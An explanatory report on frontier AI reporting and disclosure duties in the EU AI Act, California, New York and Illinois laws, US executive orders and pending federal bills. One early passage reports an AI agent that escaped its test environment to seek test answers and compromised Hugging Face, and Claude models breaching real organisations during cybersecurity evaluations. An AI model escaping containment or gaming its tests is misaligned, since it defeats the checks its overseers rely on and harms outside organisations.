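# Mandatory reporting requirements for frontier AI development in the United States and the European Union

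## What a reporting duty asks of an AI developer, and who owes one now

A reporting duty for frontier AI legally requires companies that train frontier models to give a public authority information about those models. A frontier model ordinarily means one of the most capable general models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most laws in this field also impose a publication duty, which requires companies to make information public, usually on their own websites. The European Union has had reporting duties in force since August 2025. The United States has no federal reporting duty, but California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

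### From training run to release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) sets the weights by training the model on text, images and other data. During training, a program measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, then shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and this repeats for weeks or months. The developer usually then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score on each attempt guides the next change to the weights. A cloud company that rents out the chips may be able to tell that a large run is under way, but only the developer knows what data went in, how much computing the whole process took and what the developer expects of the result.

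Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 116 days. FLOP here is a count, not a speed, but commentary on the laws sometimes confuses the two. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, expands the term as operations "per second". Compute is the most common legal test for which models count as frontier models.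 The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the three US states use 10²⁶.

Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. They test what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and how well its safeguards work. They publish some of the results in documents called system cards or model cards, but keep the complete results internal, along with any account of which tests they skipped.

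Tests of AI models can themselves cause security breaches. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development, as Soares (2026) describes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The agent had escaped its test environment and was looking for test answers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese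 business outlet Yicai.

A developer's own staff use a model internally before its release, and sometimes without ever releasing it, for instance to write code or run experiments for the next model. No customer or outside researcher has the model at that point, so nobody outside the company can notice a fault. California's statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count. Once a model is released, users and researchers can find problems for themselves. The developer can still see better than they can how often people misuse the model and how often the safeguards fail, at least while the model runs on the developer's own servers. It loses much of that view if it lets people download the weights.

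### Four kinds of duty

The shortest report a law can require is a notification to an authority that a model meets, or will meet, the legal threshold. It establishes little beyond the model's existence and who is responsible for it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification among the duties for the most advanced models. New York and Illinois have a similar requirement, a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement identifies the company, its offices, three contact persons and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This registers the company but does not announce a particular model. California's law has no equivalent to the disclosure statement.

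Developers must also document the model itself. In the EU, they must draw up technical documentation. Those that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, also send the authorities a model report on a top-tier model's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Under the US state laws, a developer must publish a "transparency report" by the day it deploys a new frontier model, with basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological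 weapon.

Model documentation is different from a safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models. The framework describes what the developer has committed to do, and a reader would check a model's documentation to see whether the developer did it for that model.

An incident report, by contrast, is due after an event rather than on a schedule. The EU calls the event a "serious incident" and the states call it a "critical safety incident", and the EU's term is much broader. The report itself is modest. In California, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event was related to internal use. Deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm.

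The remaining duty is to answer an authority's questions, and here the authority chooses the subject, which the law fixes in advance for the other duties. Article 91 of the EU's law lets the Commission send a developer a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission sent the first requests in August 2026. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes the view that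 the requests were more complicated than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. The three state laws contain no comparable power of their own, but New York and Illinois require each large developer to name a contact person who must receive the agency's inquiries.

### Government, public and auditor

Reports to government are normally confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must submit, by default every three months. The state must also limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The public still learns some of what is reported, because state agencies must publish or transmit yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

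Because anyone, including competitors, can read a published document, a developer in any of the three states may redact it to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A third kind of reader is an outside auditor, a private firm that the developer hires and pays. Only Illinois requires developers to use one, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has complied. The developer publishes a redacted copy of that report and sends the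 same copy to the state, so the auditor may see material that the state does not.

EU law also entitles companies that build products on someone else's model to certain documentation from the model's developer, because they need to know what they are building on.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, applies directly in every member state, and covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, including American ones. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk",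 meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

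### The president, Congress and the states

No single American body is in the Commission's position. Congress can pass a statute that binds every developer in the country, and it can also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. The president can act faster by executive order, but an order can place duties on companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute supplies the power, and the next president can revoke it, as happened to the federal reporting duty of 2023. States may regulate companies active in their territory unless federal law preempts them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal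 Preemption Debate*. The order does not itself repeal any state law. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, another order set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Companies can decline to take part in the scheme or the agreements without breaking any reporting law.

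The binding American duties therefore come from the states, and California moved first. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which was meant to implement the report's recommendations; a California State Assembly analysis called an earlier draft "very light-touch". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended final text that is closer to California's law, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

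All three laws distinguish ordinary frontier developers from "large" ones, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In New York, every frontier developer owes the basic transparency report and incident reports, while only large developers owe the framework, the registration and the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company headquartered outside the state is still covered if its model operates partly there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) treats the three laws together as a de facto national standard, with a federal statute unlikely in the near term.

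The table is current as of early December 2026. The last column names the authority that receives reports and does not cover what developers must publish.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Starting date | Recipient of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | In force and enforceable | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| United States, federal level | No reporting duty; voluntary access before release | Voluntary scheme: June 2026 | None by law; CAISI tests models by agreement |
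| California (SB 53) | In force | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Enacted, not yet in force; registration open | 1 January 2027 | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Enacted, not yet in force | Most provisions: 1 January 2027. Safety framework and audit: 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also to the Attorney General |

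## Federal reporting by executive order in the United States

President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the military, to create the only federal reporting duty that has applied specifically to frontier models. It lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. President Trump has since issued his own orders on AI, but they contain only voluntary measures for developers.

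### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI policy, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

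Companies had to describe their current and planned training of such models and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the weights and what physical and digital security protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, and explain what they had done about the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. They had nothing to report in any of these areas where they had not run tests.

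Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster (a set of machines linked so they can work on one task) also had to report it, along with its location and total computing power. This requirement applied even to companies that rent out computing without training models themselves.

The order set provisional reporting thresholds, which the Secretary could update. They covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

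The order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. That act gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The order required the Secretary to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and cloud companies would have to stop supplying any reseller that did not.

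The information that developers gave the government in 2024 is confidential. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mentions a mandatory survey of companies that the Bureau had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in the 2023 executive order. At least some companies completed it, since the proposal explains what those companies would have to file next, but the proposal does not name them or summarise their answers. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication of such answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

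### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn the one-time survey into an ongoing reporting requirement for any "covered U.S. person", which included American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country. Unlike under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer with no local entity or staff would not have had to report, even if it sold its models to Americans.

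A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered the duty for any AI model, whether or not it met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The duty would also have applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. The Bureau had tripled the order's figure for network speed, which would exclude clusters with slower links, and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, which would bring in clusters spread over several buildings. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations. A cluster's maximum speed would be calculated without "sparsity", a technique by which chips reach higher speeds by skipping zeros. Models trained mainly on biological sequences were to have a separate survey.

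The two triggers are closely related. A cluster exactly at the threshold performs at most 10²⁰ operations a second, so it needs 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster averages 35% of its maximum, the run takes 11.6 ÷ 0.35, or about 33 days. Such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Anyone who owns one can thus train a reportable model in about a month, and the cluster trigger would tell the government who has that ability before they use it. The training trigger catches companies with less hardware and more patience. A cluster a tenth of the size is not reportable in itself, but after about eleven months at 35% it too would reach 10²⁶ operations. (Whether a count of operations is a good way to pick out dangerous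 models is disputed.)

Once a company met either trigger, the rule would have worked as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Email notice of any reportable activity, under way or planned for the next six months | Company | Quarterly: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July, 15 October |
| Detailed questions | Bureau | None stated |
| Answers | Company | 30 days after receiving the questions |
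| Corrected version of an incomplete notice or answer | Company | 14 days after the Bureau says it is incomplete, repeated as necessary |
| Answers to requests for clarification | Company | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Statement that there is nothing to report | Company | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last reportable activity |

Most of the information would have come from the answers to the Bureau's questions rather than from the notice itself. The answers had to cover at least the subjects in the executive order: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. Because the last category is open-ended, the Bureau could have changed its questions as models changed without rewriting the rule.

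The six-month forecast matters because a training run can take less than a quarter. Suppose a company with a cluster at the threshold decided on 20 April to train a model it had not planned, started on 1 May and finished on 3 June. Its April notice would not mention the run, and the next notice would be due on 15 July. If the Bureau sent its questions that day, the company could take until mid-August to answer, more than two months after training ended. A run planned half a year ahead would appear in two notices before it began. The rule would have worked well for the large, slow projects of established developers, but less well for runs planned at short notice. It also gave the Bureau no power to delay a run while the Bureau read the answers.

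The Bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced. It noted that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of full-time work for one person.

### Whether a power to survey industry stretches this far

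Congress wrote the Defense Production Act so that the president could make sure American industry was able to supply the national defence, without AI safety in mind. The Bureau therefore had to show that reports on AI models served the Act's purpose, starting from the Act's broad wording. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include critical infrastructure and homeland security as well as military production.

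The Bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI models into their products, and that dual-use foundation models could improve those products further. The government might have to act to keep such models available to military suppliers, so in the Bureau's view it needs to know how many companies are developing them and what the models are like. It also needs the results of safety tests, because a model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and information about security, because hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model. Finally, it needs to know about dangerous capabilities so that it can prepare its suppliers, because adversaries or terrorists might use the models themselves.

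Critics object that the AI rule was a safety regulation presented as a survey. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, notes that section 4.2 of the order relies on a Cold War-era defence law, while concern about wider "societal harms", such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, drove the order as a whole. The Bureau's own description of its usual work supports the objection. Most of its industrial surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and some add "a few non-standard questions". The AI rule would have consisted mainly of non-standard questions, asked every quarter with no end date. A company challenging the rule could also have cited recent Supreme Court decisions that require clear congressional authorisation before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

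Defenders could answer that the Act mentions regulations and recurring reports and does not limit the president to occasional studies. It is also not obvious that sending a questionnaire to at most 15 rich companies is a power of great economic significance, since it does not forbid anything or require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. Section 4.2 itself refers to the national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, even if the rest of the order had other purposes.

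The government's case seems strongest for the questions closest to an ordinary industrial survey: who is building these models, on what hardware, and how well developers guard the weights. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself. The argument for asking about those tests, that military suppliers must be ready for whatever an enemy might do with the technology, would justify questions about almost any dangerous product. The order did not last long enough for a court to decide the matter.

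### Revocation and the order against state laws

President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The comment period on the proposed rule had ended on 11 October 2024, but the Bureau had not issued a final version. After the rescission, nothing directed the Bureau to finish the rule. The quarterly reporting duty never came into force, and the January 2024 survey remains the only data collection the Bureau described.

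Rescinding an executive order does not change the statute that authorized it, so a later president could give the same instruction again if the survey power in the Defense Production Act is still in force. Much of that act lapses unless Congress renews it. A reporting duty that a new president could not rescind would require a statute, which the FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress propose.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws revived the possibility of federal reporting requirements. Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). The standard would be mainly a way to displace state requirements,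 whereas reporting under Biden's order was meant to give the government information it did not have. The December order does not specify what developers would have to report.

The FCC's authority would also be open to question, because Congress gave it power over communications networks, and an AI model is not obviously one, even if people reach it through the internet. Unlike the Bureau's rule, an FCC standard would have to override state law as well as bind companies. As of December 2026, the FCC has imposed no such standard.

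### Voluntary access under the order of June 2026

Concern about cyberattacks led to the next order, and that concern grew after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and one early draft would reportedly have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft asked for access 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing of that version in May, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for up to 30 days.

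Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process was to measure how good a model is at cyber operations and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered, give it access to the model, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early and are meant to use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30-day period of government access comes before the planned release to those partners, not to the public, so the government may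 see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the 2026 order sets up an optional scheme and lets the government test models itself instead of relying on companies' accounts of their own tests. Direct testing gives the government better evidence about whatever it chooses to test. But the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold. The scheme also does not include reporting on planned training runs, the security of model weights or the results of tests on biological weapons. Developers could work out from a published number whether the 2023 order covered them, but they have to ask whether the 2026 order does.

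Under the order, nothing in section 3 shall be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing system on the order, but the clause does not repeal their powers under other laws. It also does not mention reporting, so a reporting requirement would not contradict it, but the order does not create one.

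All five developers with CAISI agreements made those agreements before the June order, OpenAI and Anthropic as early as 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and self-interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

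The law firm Lathrop GPM's alert *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* presents the June order as building on the December one. Under the two orders, the administration is trying to remove the binding duties that states place on developers, and it has offered a confidential, optional process instead of a binding federal duty.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The June order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports, citing people familiar with the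 meeting, that officials told a handful of companies on 4 August that they would not publish the framework. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's.

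Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the briefing, alongside the three that had seen the draft, and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap if these models come close to closed ones in hacking ability, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The White House also reportedly accepted the companies' request to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. In A/B testing, a developer gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results, so some users may try a model before the government has.

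Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August how it would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Keeping the benchmarks secret is defensible because they could show attackers how to measure and improve their own systems. That reasoning applies less clearly to the list of participants or the procedure for appeals.

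Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued to obtain the framework and related records on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's page on the case, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legal authority or oversight by Congress. The claim that the executive branch is choosing goes beyond the text of the June order, which gives the government no veto over a release. A government also needs little legal authority to ask for something that companies may refuse. Allen's criticism is stronger when applied to the selection of trusted partners, where officials help to decide which of a developer's customers get a powerful model first.

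On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records, despite its September agreement with the group, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site that follows AI lawsuits, describes the index of withheld records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The only record the government cites on the scheme's legal basis is a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

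These descriptions are the best public evidence that the scheme is in use, although the index does not name the labs. Officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework, which implies that at least one model had already qualified as covered. They also had developers' customer lists, so they have received information as well as access to models through the voluntary scheme.

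There is no official list of participants, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive", according to CBS News. The evidence on Anthropic is indirect. According to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British government's AI testing institute until American agencies had tested them, and an official described this as policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. This makes it seem likely that the model went through the federal process.

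A company that refuses to take part may still face consequences. Campus Technology points out that the government can use contracts, research funding and export controls as leverage. Anthropic has already faced some government pressure. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Tom's Hardware reported a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials' role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer might reasonably treat the 30-day review as compulsory for business purposes. But unlike a legal duty, this pressure has no published terms, and a company has no clear way to know when it has done enough.

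On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent outsider to assess them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. But the internal team and the outside auditor report to a committee of the company's board, not to a government agency. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text states that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

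## The bills that would put a federal reporting duty into law

Four proposals from 2026 would write different forms of a federal reporting duty into law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members of each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They took it from the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft they had released in June.

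Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, which covers only incidents and similar warning signs. In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that developers give the NSA access to their models before release. The fourth proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic, which had been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October.

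All four bills would give the federal government more information than it can demand now. The disputes are mainly about which developers to cover, what officials may do once they have a report, and whether states may keep requiring more.

### Which developers would have to report

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. This tier has no minimum revenue. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months and across affiliated companies. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in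 revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

These tests would classify companies differently than the state laws do, which use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on its models would count as large under the bill but not in California. A software company that has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI counts as large in California if it trains a frontier model. Under the bill, it would have only the basic duties because its AI spending over 36 months comes to just $900 million.

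A developer must meet both figures to leave the bottom tier. The spending test includes companies that raise a great deal from investors before they have many customers, but a developer with nothing to sell stays in the bottom tier however much it spends. It might also have little to disclose there, because the transparency report is due when a model is deployed. A company that used a frontier model only internally would publish nothing, and would not have to report anything to the government until something went wrong.

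The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must consider every two years whether to do so, but may not lower them. One argument for this rule is that as chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10²⁶ operations with models that are unremarkable by then. Another is that the rule prevents the regulator from extending its own reach.

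Better training methods also reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and is therefore covered by the bill, would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer would not have to report it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, which is odd because those advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, and only Congress could do that.

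Moran's bill sets no fixed numerical threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A small model that was very good at hacking could therefore qualify. The weakness is that the Secretary would have to know what a model can do before designating it, but its developer would have no duty to tell the Secretary anything until it was designated. As under the June 2026 order, developers would have to wait for the government to tell them whether they were covered.

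That wait could be long. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on cyber incidents in 2022, there is still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report. Khan makes the point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules.

Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061) also defines the models it covers by capability. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health, according to the law firm King & Spalding's account of the bill, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). This is close to the definition in Biden's 2023 order. A new board based at NIST would write and revise the tests for whether a model meets the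 bill's definition.

### What they would have to disclose

Most of the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties follow the state laws, as did those in the draft it came from. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws clause by clause. The table shows what each tier would add.

| Tier | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report on the model | By the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
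| | Report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary | 72 hours |
| Large | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | One year after enactment; review every year |
| | Register its offices, owners and contact persons | One year after enactment; renew every year |
| | Send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule |
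| | Hire an independent auditor to check compliance with the framework | Every year |
| Very large | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

The bill differs from the state laws in a few ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law with a framework that committed it to very little. A developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy, whereas the states only require it to keep one. The text is inconsistent about audit reports, because the general clause on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full version, while the clauses on audits mention only a redacted one. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws. Any member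 of the public, including an employee of the developer, could report an incident in confidence, but the bill would not stop the developer from dismissing an employee who did so.

The FRONTIER Act would not require companies in any tier to announce a training run. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required companies to report runs and large computing clusters up to six months ahead. Registration under the Act would identify the developers, but routine information about a particular model would first come in a quarterly summary or on the day of deployment.

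An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The assessor of a very large developer, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This will be hard to apply to a general model, because its benefits are spread over thousands of uses and the developer knows them best. A model with very large expected benefits could also pass despite substantial risk.

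The procedure limits the developer's chance to soften the findings. The assessor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor has seven more days to give an opinion on that response. The developer must also file its own account with the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. If the assessor later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within a week.

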